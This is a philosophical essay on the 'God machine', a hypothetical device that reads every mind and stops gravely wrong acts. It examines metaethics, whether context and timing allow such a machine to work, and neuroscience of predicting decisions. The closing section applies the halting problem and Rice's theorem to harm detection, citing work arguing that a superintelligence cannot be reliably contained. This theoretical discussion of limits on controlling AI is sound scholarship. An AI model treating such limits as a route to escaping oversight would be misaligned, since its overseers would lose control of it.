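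Moral realists think that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes or feels about them. For them, an infallible machine is one whose verdicts always match the moral facts. Recognising such a machine would be harder than defining it. If it produced a moral truth that no human being had discovered, people would have to take its superiority on faith, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins say. They also mention moral sceptics, who think that moral truths exist but that people cannot know them. A sceptic could accept that someone might build an infallible machine by luck, but not that anyone could know it was infallible.

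Error theorists hold that there are no moral truths. If they are right, nothing anyone does is morally wrong, and even a device that does nothing would guarantee a future without moral mistakes.

For a relativist, an act is wrong only relative to the moral code of some person or society. A machine could be infallible about a given code, much as a computer can be infallible about which moves the rules of chess allow. But that would not settle which code it should apply, so the instruction "no moral mistakes" is incomplete until someone specifies whose code counts. If the machine applies the code of each person's own society, it will allow slavery wherever the society approves of it, and by that standard it will have made no mistake. If it applies one code to everyone, it will make mistakes by the standards of other codes.

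Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval or a similar attitude rather than describing the act. Parfit's *Normativity* (2006) discusses a related view held by the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that to say something matters is to express concern about it. When a Swiss friend became convinced that nothing matters, Hare asked whose concern was in question, and the friend did care about many things. Parfit objected that this question may not help someone who doubts whether anything matters. Similarly, learning whose attitudes the machine's verdicts match may not help someone who wonders whether those verdicts are correct.

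Expressivists can still make sense of moral mistakes. Some say that a person who admits his moral views may be mistaken is allowing that he might give some of them up if he were, for example, better informed or more sympathetic. An infallible machine would then be one whose verdicts nobody would reject after improving in such ways. But calling a change in someone's outlook an improvement expresses approval of it, so two people who approved of different changes could call different machines infallible. On the expressivist view, they would be disagreeing in attitude, and no independent moral fact would settle which machine was infallible.

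## The argument that a machine could not tell wrong acts from permissible ones

Harris doubts that the God machine could recognise a gravely wrong act when somebody was about to commit it, even if everyone agreed on which acts were gravely wrong. In his view, whether an act is wrong depends on circumstances that a machine will not find by examining people's brains.

Whether a killing is murder can depend on facts about someone other than the killer. A murderer and a woman fighting off an attacker may both intend to kill, and both may be frightened and furious, but she is not a murderer, because her attacker was trying to kill her. Rape depends even more plainly on another person. Two men may feel the same desire and be equally sure that their partners are willing, though only one of them is right. In English law, under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, the other man commits rape if his belief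 was unreasonable in all the circumstances, including anything he did to find out whether his partner consented. He may remember some of those circumstances, but his partner's refusal was never in his brain.

### Harris's examples

In *How Narrow the Strait!*, Harris draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark in *Philosophical Investigations* that even God, had he looked into our minds, could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. Suppose a woman says "He's late again" about a man called Peter, who has an identical twin. The picture in her mind fits both brothers. Her remark is about Peter because she had arranged to meet him, and nobody could discover that by inspecting the picture. If the object of a passing thought can depend on what happened earlier, so can the object of an intention to harm somebody.

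Harris also uses the example of grief, a concept tied to events. A person grieves over a death or some other loss, and someone who felt the same heaviness only because of a drug would not be grieving. Wittgenstein thought it strange to say that a man felt deep grief for one second, though he might feel a violent pain for that long. A machine that examined one second of the man's brain activity could at best find the feelings that go with grief. The comparison with murder is imperfect, however, because grief may depend on what a person believes, which a machine could in principle read. A woman still grieves if a hospital wrongly tells her that her husband has died, but a man who wrongly believes that he has killed his wife has not murdered her.

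Other examples come from emergencies. Harris cites a 2004 BBC report about a woman in rural Mexico, hours from the nearest hospital, who performed a caesarean on herself with a kitchen knife. She and her son survived. According to Moseley's review of *How to be Good*, Harris's 2016 book on moral enhancement, Harris suspects the machine might stop someone in her position. It might also stop an amateur from performing a roadside tracheotomy, cutting into a choking person's windpipe so that he can breathe.

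A machine that recognised only that somebody was about to push a blade into a body would get both cases wrong. One that could read intentions might get them right, because the woman wanted to deliver her baby and the amateur wants the casualty to breathe. Moseley presents the cases as part of Harris's defence of the freedom to do wrong, which is odd, since neither person does anything wrong. But that makes the objection more widely persuasive, because even someone who sees no value in the freedom to murder should object to a machine that stops people from saving lives.

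Justified violence is harder for the machine to recognize, because the person may intend to kill. During the Belgrade debate between Harris and Savulescu, the questioner described a mother who kills a person to save her baby from attack. Harris said that everyone would think her justified, and that he would not want to take away the capacity for rage she might need.

Suppose a father finds a man attacking his daughter and starts to hit him. While the man is still holding her, the father is defending her. Once the man has let go and lies helpless on the ground, any further blows are revenge. The father's rage may be the same throughout, and he may be too angry to notice the change, but his blows stop being permissible once the man is helpless.

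Harris has stated his conclusion with varying confidence. In *How to be Good*, he writes that "context is not accessible to the God Machine or even (often) to God herself" (quoted by Moseley). *Moral Blindness*, published the same year, says only that it is "not clear" that even a machine with a god's powers of thought could make the relevant distinctions. The book's wording is puzzling if taken literally, because a God who knows everything knows the context of every act. It makes more sense as an echo of Wittgenstein's remark, in which God looks only into minds.

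### The same doubt about drugs

Harris had already made a similar objection to drugs. Douglas had suggested that a treatment might make people morally better by weakening emotions that interfere with good motives, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violent aggression. In 2010 Harris replied that any moral life also requires the traits that seem to lead to wickedness. He cited the philosopher Peter Strawson, whose essay *Freedom and Resentment* treats some strong hostile emotions as an essential part of valuable attitudes to other people. Someone who felt no strong aversion to a man who had tortured their family would lack something that morality needs. A drug would therefore have to weaken the aversions that people are wrong to have and leave the others alone. Harris called this a "baby and bathwater" problem. He hoped it could be solved but doubted that such a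 drug would ever exist.

In Belgrade he raised the same worry about sympathy. A drug might make him rush to help a person in pain in front of him, but make him less aware of people in greater need whom he could not see. Savulescu mentioned that one of his students, Sylvia Terbeck, had found that propranolol, a common drug for high blood pressure, reduced subconscious racial bias. This suggests that a drug can weaken an aversion people are better off without, but not that it would spare the aversions Strawson had in mind.

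In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu denied that a moral life requires a low level of empathy or a high level of physical aggression. They accepted that it might require some anger, for instance to make offenders change their ways, but thought a sense of justice would keep the anger proportionate and direct it at people who deserved it. Harris had also feared that a biological treatment for racism might weaken family ties. They replied that weaker ties would be welcome to the extent that they reduced nepotism. They admitted that moral enhancement had risks, but said that so did the cognitive enhancement Harris supported, and they agreed with him that nobody can ensure safety.

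Another of their examples shows when precise targeting is feasible in principle. Hormonal castration reduces a paedophile's sex drive, and so the risk that he will abuse children, but it also deprives him of sexual enjoyment. Persson and Savulescu would prefer a treatment that redirected his desires towards adults. Its designers could specify the target in advance because sex with a child is never permissible. They could not specify in advance which aggression to prevent, because aggression is sometimes right.

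Douglas conceded this in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Aggression may be desirable in a soldier fighting a just war or a passer-by who sees an assault, and sympathy for victims helps a charity worker but can mislead a judge. Moral enhancement therefore requires fine-tuning to the person and the situation. Douglas took the history of blunter methods seriously. In 1969 the physiologist José Delgado published a book on controlling behaviour by electrical stimulation of the brain, which he had used to stop a charging bull. Within months other scientists were defending its use to quell civil rights riots. But Douglas pointed out that nearly every medical treatment does harm in excess, and that doctors respond by using treatments cautiously and trying to make them more precise. He concluded that Harris had shown only that altering emotions directly is sometimes wrong.

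These are good answers for drugs, because the person who takes the drug still judges the situation. A mother with a stronger sense of justice can still see who is attacking her child and decide how hard to hit him. Douglas's example is a judge who knows that a racist upbringing biases him and takes a drug to correct the bias. The God machine avoids one weakness of drugs, since it changes a single decision and leaves the underlying emotion intact. It could let the mother act on her rage on the one occasion when she needs to. But it would have to recognise that occasion itself, because it could not rely on the person whose mind it was changing to do so.

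### The steps of the argument

Harris does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to need these steps:

1. To stop grave wrongs without stopping permissible acts, the machine must tell which of the things people are about to do are gravely wrong.
2. Whether an act is gravely wrong often depends on circumstances outside the brain of the person doing it.
3. The machine reads that person's brain and has no other access to the circumstances.
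4. Nobody can reliably infer the circumstances from that person's brain alone.
5. Therefore the machine can tell gravely wrong acts from permissible ones only some of the time, and not with sufficient reliability.

Premise 1 assumes that the machine has to judge acts case by case. It could instead block every intentional killing, justified or not. If the machine works on everybody, this would not be disastrous for the mother, because the attacker would change his mind before she had to do anything. Much justified violence is a response to unjustified violence, and would be unnecessary if the machine prevented both. The soldier would have no just war to fight, for example, if the machine also stopped the invaders.

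However, the simple rule would stop a doctor from ending a dying patient's life at his request, which some countries allow. It would also prevent a victim from killing an attacker in self-defence whenever the machine failed to stop the attack. Designers could not use such a rule for rape or wounding, because nobody would accept a machine that blocked all sex or all surgery. For those acts at least, the machine has to distinguish wrong cases from permissible ones.

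Premise 2 is true if wrongness depends on the facts. If it depended only on what the agent believed, the machine would need little information from outside the agent's brain. But such a machine would let a man continue having sex with an unwilling partner if he sincerely thought she was willing. Persson and Savulescu justify the machine by the harm it spares victims, so they can hardly judge wrongness by the agent's beliefs alone.

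However, the premise is limited by the word "often". A man who plans to torture a child for pleasure has a purpose that no circumstances would excuse, and the purpose is in his own mind. Harris's argument does not apply to such cases, which are among those for which people would most want the machine.

Premise 4 needs some qualification, because perception brings a good deal of context into the brain. The mother can see the attacker and hear her child, so a machine that could read her perceptions would have evidence about both. But that evidence is reliable only if she perceives the situation accurately. A man with paranoid delusions may take a harmless neighbour for a murderer, and his fear and his intention to defend himself could match hers in every respect. A closer reading of his brain might not expose the mistake, but the machine would discover it if it also read the neighbour's brain.

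### Reading every mind

Premise 3 is the weakest, because the God machine that Persson and Savulescu describe monitors "all the mental states of every human person", not only those of the person about to act. It would find no murderous intention in the neighbour. It would detect whether a woman was willing, which a jury has to infer from testimony. It could also detect what each bystander had seen and how soon an ambulance crew expected to arrive. Designers could also give it access to cameras, medical records and the location of every phone.

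Wittgenstein's remark has little force against a machine connected to people from the embryo stage, as in the 2012 story, because such a machine could keep a lifelong record of each person's brain activity. If it could interpret the record, it would find the woman's arrangement to meet Peter, and Peter's memory of making it. Wittgenstein's point was that God could not see in our minds whom we were speaking of, which leaves open whether God could find out by looking at what we had done before.

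Moseley replies that if the machine were omniscient, it could consider everything relevant and determine whether an act of violence was justified, and he asks why Harris would doubt this. Like Savulescu's appeal to perfect information in Belgrade, this defends the thought experiment but not the feasibility of a real machine. The reply that gives the machine access to every mind and a great many sensors is better because it identifies where the information would come from, though it requires more equipment than the 2012 story provides.

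Even a machine with all this information would have to judge whether an act was wrong. Harris thinks that morality is basically a matter of choosing what is best all things considered, and Moseley takes him to hold that moral judgements are holistic, meaning that they depend on the whole situation. One more fact can therefore reverse a verdict. Cutting into a choking man's windpipe may be right if he will otherwise suffocate, but it is wrong if a paramedic is already beside him with the proper equipment, and it may be wrong if he has refused such treatment. Nobody could list every such combination of facts in advance.

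Harris's objection is a good one against a machine that compares acts with a fixed list. But people judge emergencies without a complete list, and Harris does not explain why a machine with the same information could not learn to do so. He also fears that the machine might reason its way to a monstrous rule, which would require sophisticated reasoning. He can still raise both worries because they apply to different designs, the first to a machine that only follows a list and is too crude to judge emergencies, and the second to one that can judge them but may not do what its designers intended.

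### What would remain out of reach

Some facts would not be in anyone's mind or in any record. At the roadside, perhaps nobody knows whether the casualty is choking or has had a heart attack. He is unconscious, so reading his mind would reveal neither what is wrong with him nor whether he consents to the operation. The machine might find out what he had said or thought about such things in the past, but many people have never considered whether they would want a stranger to cut their throat open in an emergency.

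Gaps of this kind would rule out a guarantee that nobody will ever do anything wrong given the facts, but they are a weaker objection to the God machine. If a rescuer acts reasonably on the available evidence and turns out to be mistaken, few people would call his act gravely wrong. A machine that had collected everyone's evidence would also usually be in a better position to judge than he was.

In other cases people may know all the facts and still disagree. Suppose a woman kills her violent husband in his sleep because she is convinced he will eventually kill her. The machine could detect his intentions and her fear, and might establish that she had no safe way to leave. People who accepted all of this would still disagree about whether she was justified, and more sensors would not settle the question.

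Persson and Savulescu's elected assembly, which would review borderline types of action, would only partly help. Other types, such as killing and torturing "innocent and non-consenting people", would stay on a black list permanently. The machine would still have to work out which type each act belonged to, and to apply the words "innocent" and "non-consenting" it would have to draw the distinctions that Harris doubts it could draw. Persson and Savulescu do not answer that doubt in their 2016 article.

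Consent would be a problem even if the machine could read both people's minds perfectly. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or something a person must communicate. If a woman is willing but has given no sign of it, she consents on the first view but not on the second. Courts avoid part of this difficulty because they rely on evidence of what people said and did. A machine that read minds would also find people who were half willing, or willing one moment and reluctant the next, and it would need a rule that no court has had to make about how much reluctance is too much for consent.

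The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one stated in *How to be Good*. Two people could be in the same mental state while only one of them was about to do something gravely wrong, so a machine that examined only their brains, however finely, could not tell them apart. The argument does not rule out a machine that also has information about the victim, the surroundings and the past, although that machine would still face unknown facts and unsettled moral questions, as human judges do.

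## Whether a decision can be known before it is made

A machine that could distinguish murder from self-defence would still have to detect the right moment to intervene, and the two main descriptions of the God machine differ on when that is. In Savulescu and Persson's 2012 description, the machine intervenes once a person has formed the intention to murder and will inevitably act on it. In their 2016 description, it intervenes when someone is about to decide on such an act, or immediately after the decision. Sparrow, replying to the 2012 article, first describes the machine as preventing people from forming the desire to do something seriously immoral, but elsewhere as acting when they intend to do it.

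Each version of the machine has to detect something different. Suppose Neil will inherit his uncle's house. On Monday he starts wishing his uncle were dead. On Friday night he sits in his car outside the house with a gun, wondering whether to kill his uncle, and after ten minutes he decides to. He goes upstairs, finds him asleep and pulls the trigger.

A machine that looked for murderous desires would find one in Neil on Monday, but it would find the same desire in many nephews who will never hurt anyone. To act just before Neil decides, while he is still wondering in the car, the machine needs some sign of how his deliberation will end. To act just after he decides, it only has to detect the decision. The 2012 version has to detect the decision and also predict with certainty that Neil won't lose his nerve on the stairs.

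The earlier the machine acts, the more people it will stop who would have stopped themselves. If it waits, it will stop fewer of them, but it may act too late to prevent some killings, especially those that follow the decision almost at once, as when a drunk grabs a bottle in a fight.

Let *q* be the probability, given everything the machine can detect at a particular moment, that Neil will fire the gun. It might be one in a million on Monday, one in two in the car and nine in ten on the stairs. A machine that must never make a mistake can intervene only when *q* has reached 1, and it has to finish before the shot, so the speed that Persson and Savulescu give their machine matters. If it took a minute to change a mind, it would have to act while Neil might still turn back, but if it took a few nanoseconds, it could wait until his finger had started to move.

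### Removing an intention

Waiting that long would be unpleasant for the uncle if he woke up. In a note to *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, Young wonders whether the victim would be afraid. Everyone in the story knows that the machine prevents murder, so the victim might feel only what people feel on a rollercoaster. But he would learn that the other man wanted to kill him, which would probably damage their relationship. Young sees avoiding this as an advantage of intervening earlier.

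Young's larger objection is that he doubts the story is intelligible. He places an intention between a desire and the behaviour that results from it, except perhaps when people act under coercion. On a common view of this kind, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson, Neil intends to kill his uncle because he wants money and believes that the killing would get it for him. One can develop Young's objection by asking which of these mental states the machine changes.

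If the machine erases only the intention, Neil still wants the money and still believes that killing his uncle is the way to get it, so he may form the same intention again a second later. The machine could keep erasing it, but then Neil would have what seemed to him a good reason to kill his uncle and no reason to hold back, and yet he would never decide to do it. People who change their minds can usually say why, but Neil could not, and he might start to suspect the machine.

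Erasing Neil's desire for money would be more stable, but that desire also gets him to work in the morning, so removing it would change much more than one decision. The machine might instead give him a false belief, for example that his uncle has left the house to an animal charity, but the belief would last only until he mentioned it to his uncle.

People in the story know about the machine, which raises a further difficulty. In 1973 the philosopher Robert Audi argued that someone who intends to do something must believe that he will do it, or at least that he probably will. If Audi was right, nobody who fully trusted the machine to stop murders could intend to commit one. The machine could then detect murderous intentions only in people who doubted that it worked.

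These difficulties show that the story lacks detail, not that it is incoherent. People do lose intentions without acquiring a reason against them, as when they get distracted or lose interest. Persson and Savulescu allow for this when they write that the machine might make someone forget about the whole thing. The machine could also distract Neil until the mood passed, or make him suddenly feel sorry for his uncle, which would give him a reason of his own to go home. To meet Audi's point, the designers could set the machine to respond when someone starts trying to kill, whether or not he expects to succeed.

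The missing details matter to the claim that the machine is gentle and that nobody notices it. A change to a single decision may not last unless it also affects a good deal else. Young's objection seems less serious for a drug that reduces anger, because the drug isn't meant to remove a particular intention while leaving everything that produced it in place.

### The observer who waits for a sign

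Both the early version of the machine and the freaky mechanism need a prior sign, an event before a decision from which an observer could tell what the decision will be. Diéguez and Véliz note in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* that the God machine closely resembles Frankfurt's original example. As they retell it, Black wants Jones to shoot Smith and has arranged to manipulate Jones secretly if he shows any hesitation. Jones shoots Smith of his own accord, so Black never interferes. Jones seems responsible for the shooting even though he could not have avoided it.

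Hesitation is a poor sign of what someone will decide, since many people hesitate and then go ahead. Black can accept that because he only wants Smith dead and doesn't mind manipulating Jones unnecessarily. The designers of the God machine would want to avoid unnecessary manipulation, so they need a better sign.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet separately argued that no sign can do what Frankfurt's example requires. Suppose Jones always blushes a moment before he decides to shoot someone. The blush, or whatever in his brain causes it, either guarantees that he will decide to shoot or does not.

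If Jones's decision can be known infallibly before he makes it, then something that happened earlier already determined it. Frankfurt's example was supposed to persuade everyone, including libertarians about free will, who think that earlier events cannot determine a free decision. A libertarian will deny that Jones decided freely, and Frankfurt cannot assume that he did without begging the question.

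If the blush does not guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide not to shoot after he has blushed. He has the alternative the example was supposed to take away, and Black can be wrong about what he will do.

Philosophers use this dilemma to argue about responsibility, but it has different consequences for someone who wants to build a machine. The first half is not a problem for her. She does not have to convince libertarians of anything, and her machine would benefit if brain events do fix decisions in advance. Harris is also not well placed to rely on the second half, since Persson and Savulescu quote him as saying that "some version of compatibilism is probably right". Compatibilism is the view that people can be free even if earlier events determine everything they do.

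But determinism would not be enough to make the early version work. While Neil is in the car, his daughter might ring to ask when he is coming home, and he might drive off ashamed. Even if earlier events determined both the call and its effect on him, an observer who examined only his brain a minute earlier could not have known that he would leave, because the call depended on events outside it. The early version needs a sign that settles the decision and that the machine can detect, but determinism guarantees only that the decision follows from the state of the whole world.

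If decisions are not determined, an early version of the machine cannot be infallible, no matter how good its sensors are. Suppose that nine in ten people who show a certain pattern of brain activity go on to decide to kill, and that nothing else distinguishes the tenth. If the machine intervenes whenever it detects the pattern, it will wrongly change the tenth person's mind, but if it ignores the pattern, the other nine will decide to kill.

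Alfred Mele and David Robb replied to the dilemma in 1998 with an example in which nobody needs a sign to predict the decision. Black wants Bob to steal Ann's car. He starts a process in Bob's brain that will, exactly an hour later, make Bob decide to steal it, unless Bob makes that decision by himself at that very moment. The process does not monitor or respond to Bob's thoughts. Bob does decide by himself at that moment, and nothing determined that he would. He seems responsible, though he could not have decided otherwise.

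Critics have asked what happens if Bob's own deliberation is about to end in a decision to leave the car alone at the same moment that Black's process is due to take effect. Mele and Robb have to say that the process would prevent that decision. Philosophers disagree about whether it could be certain to do so without interfering with Bob's deliberation beforehand. If Mele and Robb are right that it could, their example shows that someone can be unable to decide otherwise even though no event reveals his decision in advance.

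A God machine built on this plan would run a process in Neil's brain, and everyone else's, that produced a decision not to murder whenever the person failed to make that decision unaided. It would not wait until someone was about to decide. The plan would avoid both halves of the dilemma. Bad predictions would cause no false alarms, because the process would play no part in the decisions of people who were going to refrain anyway.

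In Mele and Robb's example, Black knows exactly which decision he wants from Bob and when, but the machine would have to determine which decisions to rule out for every person at every moment. The example removes the need to predict the decision, but the machine would still have to distinguish murder from justified killing.

A machine that acts after the decision avoids the dilemma more simply, because it does not have to predict the decision. It faces a similar problem only if it has to predict with certainty that Neil will carry out his plan, as the 2012 version does. Experiments could help determine how long a person remains able to back out.

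### Experiments on predicting and cancelling movements

The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in 1983. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes how participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist when they felt like it, and noted when they became aware of the urge. The times they noted were about 200 milliseconds before the movement. Electrodes on the scalp detected the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that typically comes before voluntary movements. It began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge.

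The result suggests that the brain shows signs of a movement before the person is aware of wanting to make it, which looks encouraging for the early version of the machine. But the readiness potential is too faint to stand out in a single scalp recording, so Libet averaged the recordings of many movements, working backwards from movements that had taken place. His method could show that a build-up came before the average movement, but not how often a similar build-up occurred without a movement following. A machine would need this information to avoid false alarms.

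The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger has proposed that much of the early build-up is random. On his account, brain activity drifts up and down, and a person with no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another tends to move when the activity crosses a threshold. When researchers average the activity from the seconds before each movement, they see a steady rise, even though nothing had yet determined that the person would move. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, either.

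According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, Libet believed that people could still veto an action after the readiness potential had begun, so that someone who felt an urge to hit another person could stop himself.

Libet's participants chose only when to move. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, gave people a choice between two buttons, one for each hand. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched a stream of letters. They pressed either button whenever they liked, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they made up their minds. From patterns of activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, the researchers could predict which button someone would choose up to ten seconds before the person was aware of having decided. (A press release distributed by idw, a German science news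 service, gives seven seconds. Scanners of this kind measure changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons, and the longer figure allows for the delay.)

The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. If both buttons are equally likely and the errors fall evenly on each, each prediction supplies about 3 per cent of the information needed to know which one the person will press. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and found that the front of the prefrontal cortex was the first area to carry information about the choice. The two teams shared members, so this was not a fully independent check.

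Predictions can be more accurate with better instruments. In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They predicted a decision to move with more than 80 per cent accuracy about 700 milliseconds before the time at which the patients reported making it. So the 60 per cent figure partly reflects the coarseness of brain scanners and is not an upper limit on prediction.

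These results do not settle whether earlier events determine decisions. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* considers torn decisions, in which two or more options seem equally good and the person just picks one. Libet's readiness potential might help cause such a decision to happen without influencing which option the person picks. The article also denies that the experiment with two buttons, which seems to close this gap, gives any good reason to reject indeterminism. An accuracy of 60 per cent is not such a reason, because brain activity could make one button slightly more likely and still leave the choice open. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both button experiments, said in the press release for the first that it was not yet clear whether people could still reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

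Haynes and others later tested this with movements. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) had people play against a computer that monitored their brain activity. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to the God machine. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, about two seconds after a green light came on, participants could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they chose. They won points if they pressed it before a red light came on. At first the red light came on at random. The researchers used the recordings from this phase to train a computer to recognise the readiness potential, and in the next phase the computer turned on the red light when it predicted a movement.

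People could cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the foot would have moved. If it came on later, they moved anyway. *Probing for Intentions*, a methods article with nearly the same title as the 2025 paper, cites an estimate of 130 milliseconds by Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett, who interrupted people with a signal to cancel any movement they were about to make. The article warns that such interruptions may disturb how people form intentions.

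These figures suggest that Neil's shot becomes inevitable only in about the last fifth of a second. If the machine acts when it first detects a readiness potential, it may stop him when he was about to stop himself. If it waits for the point of no return, it has up to 200 milliseconds left. It can probably use more of that time than the people in the experiment could, since they must have spent part of it seeing the red light and reacting to it. But by then it may be too late to change Neil's mind, because the command to move may already be on its way to his finger. The machine might have to block the nerves, and he would notice that his finger had not moved.

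The machine would also have to detect when the point of no return had passed. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which summarises the experiment, notes that this point probably varies from one movement to the next and may be impossible to detect in a single case. It therefore advises against using such signals to trigger any critical action, since people would lose the chance to change their minds. The advice concerns devices that carry out a user's movement early, but the same reason applies to a machine that treats the early signs of a movement as a final decision.

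*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, a 2025 paper, describes a paralysed person with electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. A computer decoded the person's intention to move and stimulated the hand muscles, making the hand move. The neurons fired at about the same time as the person began to feel the intention. This timing favours a machine that detects an intention as it forms over one that detects it beforehand, though the evidence comes from one person and one kind of movement.

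Other researchers have put implants in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that Richard Andersen's team wants to capture intentions and early planning to improve prosthetic devices. The signals there come from many parts of the brain, and Andersen says his team can decode a wide variety of things from them. The article takes seriously the possibility that such devices will gain access to preconscious thought.

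Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, studied people who were typing words instead of flexing a wrist. In two experiments, they interrupted 51 participants at unpredictable moments to ask what they were experiencing, and found that conscious intentions emerged more than a second before they acted. That is at least five times as long as the 200 milliseconds Libet's participants reported, though the tasks and methods differ too much for a strict comparison. If the same is true of more serious acts, a machine that waits for a conscious intention would have more time to intervene than Libet's figures suggest. However, the researchers learned about the intentions mainly by asking, and someone planning a murder might not answer truthfully.

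### From a button press to a killing

Pressing a button in a laboratory has no consequences, and participants have no reason to prefer one button to the other. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* discusses experiments by Uri Maoz and others that suggest the readiness potential precedes arbitrary choices like these but not more deliberate ones. In one experiment, people chose which charity should receive a donation. That choice is much less serious than deciding to kill someone, but people can make it for reasons. If the readiness potential is missing even there, the most familiar neural sign of a coming decision may be missing from the decisions that the God machine most needs to predict.

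The experimenters also limited in advance what participants could do. Schultze-Kraft's computer had to predict whether and when a participant would move a foot, but not which action they would take, because they could only press the button. Soon and colleagues predicted which action people would choose, but from only two options. Neil, by contrast, could shoot his uncle, drive home, ring a friend or fall asleep at the wheel. His finger would move in much the same way at a shooting range, so the machine would have to decode what he intended by the movement.

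A decision to kill may form gradually. Someone planning a poisoning might look up doses in March, buy the poison in April and invite the victim to dinner in May, changing his mind several times along the way. This makes the plan easier to detect, but it also makes it harder to predict whether he will carry it out. The machine could safely let him go on planning until he was about to hand over the glass. Waiting that long would be dangerous with someone who was making a virus, because he might release it by accident before he had decided to use it. In a sudden fight there may be no plan to detect, and the machine would have only the last second or so to act.

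The machine would also be hard to train. Schultze-Kraft's computer learned from recordings of participants pressing a button repeatedly, but people cannot provide repeated recordings of themselves committing murder. Designers might use recordings from other people who had killed, but they would then have to assume that a decision to kill looks similar in different brains. Once the machine was running, they could no longer check its predictions, because if it stopped Neil in the car, nobody would find out whether he would have driven home. It could learn more only if it occasionally let someone go ahead.

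None of this rules out a God machine that can wait until Neil has decided, because it does not have to know his decision in advance. If it can block a movement that has already begun, it does not have to predict whether he will change his mind either. But the guarantee machine cannot always wait. If deciding to kill someone is wrong even when no killing follows, a machine that acts after the decision has already allowed a moral mistake. A wrongful omission may involve no movement to block, so the machine would have to intervene before it was certain that the person would not have acted unaided.

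## Whether harm can be computed in advance

A machine that cannot wait until the last moment has to predict what an act will lead to. Several computer scientists argue, with proofs, that no machine could do this infallibly. If the proofs apply to the God machine, better sensors and faster computers would not make it infallible. But the proofs are about computer programs, so whether they apply depends partly on how closely a person about to act resembles a program.

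### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever, and it can be hard to tell which a given program will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and reacts only when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Suppose it reacts by stopping. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

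The halting problem is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single method can do this. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a short version of the proof. Suppose somebody has written a program, *Halt*, that always answers correctly whether a given program will stop on a given input. Since a program is just text, one program can take another as its input. They could then write a second program, *Contrary*, which takes the text of any program and uses *Halt* to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, *Contrary* loops forever, and if the answer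 is no, it stops. Now suppose *Contrary* receives its own text. If it stops, *Halt* must have answered that it would stop, so it loops. If it loops, *Halt* must have answered that it would not stop, so it stops. Both cases are contradictions, so nobody can write *Halt*.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He showed that no method can determine for every program whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves this by taking a program *q* that has the property and assuming that a program which runs for ever without producing anything lacks it. (If the endless program has the property, *q* is chosen to lack it instead.) The paper then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation and, if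 that finishes, behaves like *q*. The new program has the property exactly when the computation finishes, so anyone who could always detect the property could solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem is about what a program does, not its text. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever carry out a "fire" instruction, though anyone can check whether the word "fire" appears in the code.

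### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. The paper examines whether people could safely confine a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far cleverer than any human. A perfect control program would run another program only if doing so would harm no one, so it would need a way to detect harm in advance. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, a detector called *Harm* that always determines correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.

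Let *T* be any computation with input *I*, sealed off from the world so that it cannot hurt anyone by itself. A program, *HaltHarm*, runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people exactly when *T* finishes, so *Harm* could be used to determine whether any computation finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no such detector can exist.

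The proof is valid, but it has little to do with harm. If the last instruction plays a tune instead of causing harm, the same steps prove that no program can always determine whether another program will play a tune. This doesn't imply that a particular machine, such as a jukebox, is unpredictable.

Englert and colleagues frame the problem as an explicit moral choice. They mention a 1961 novel by Stanisław Lem in which a little black box, much like the God machine, predicts dangerous situations in everyday life and steps in to prevent them. To test whether such a device could work, they imagine an engineer with a criminal past, who seems to have repented, delivering software to control a railway switch. The software might contain a hidden instruction to send a train on to a track where people are working. She gives a robot the complete source code, and the robot has to release her if the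 software is sound and keep her in custody if it is malicious. One choice is clearly right, the robot has all the information, and nothing happens by chance. Yet no program can choose correctly for every piece of software she might have written. For some software the robot will either decide wrongly or never decide, so an innocent engineer may stay in custody for ever.

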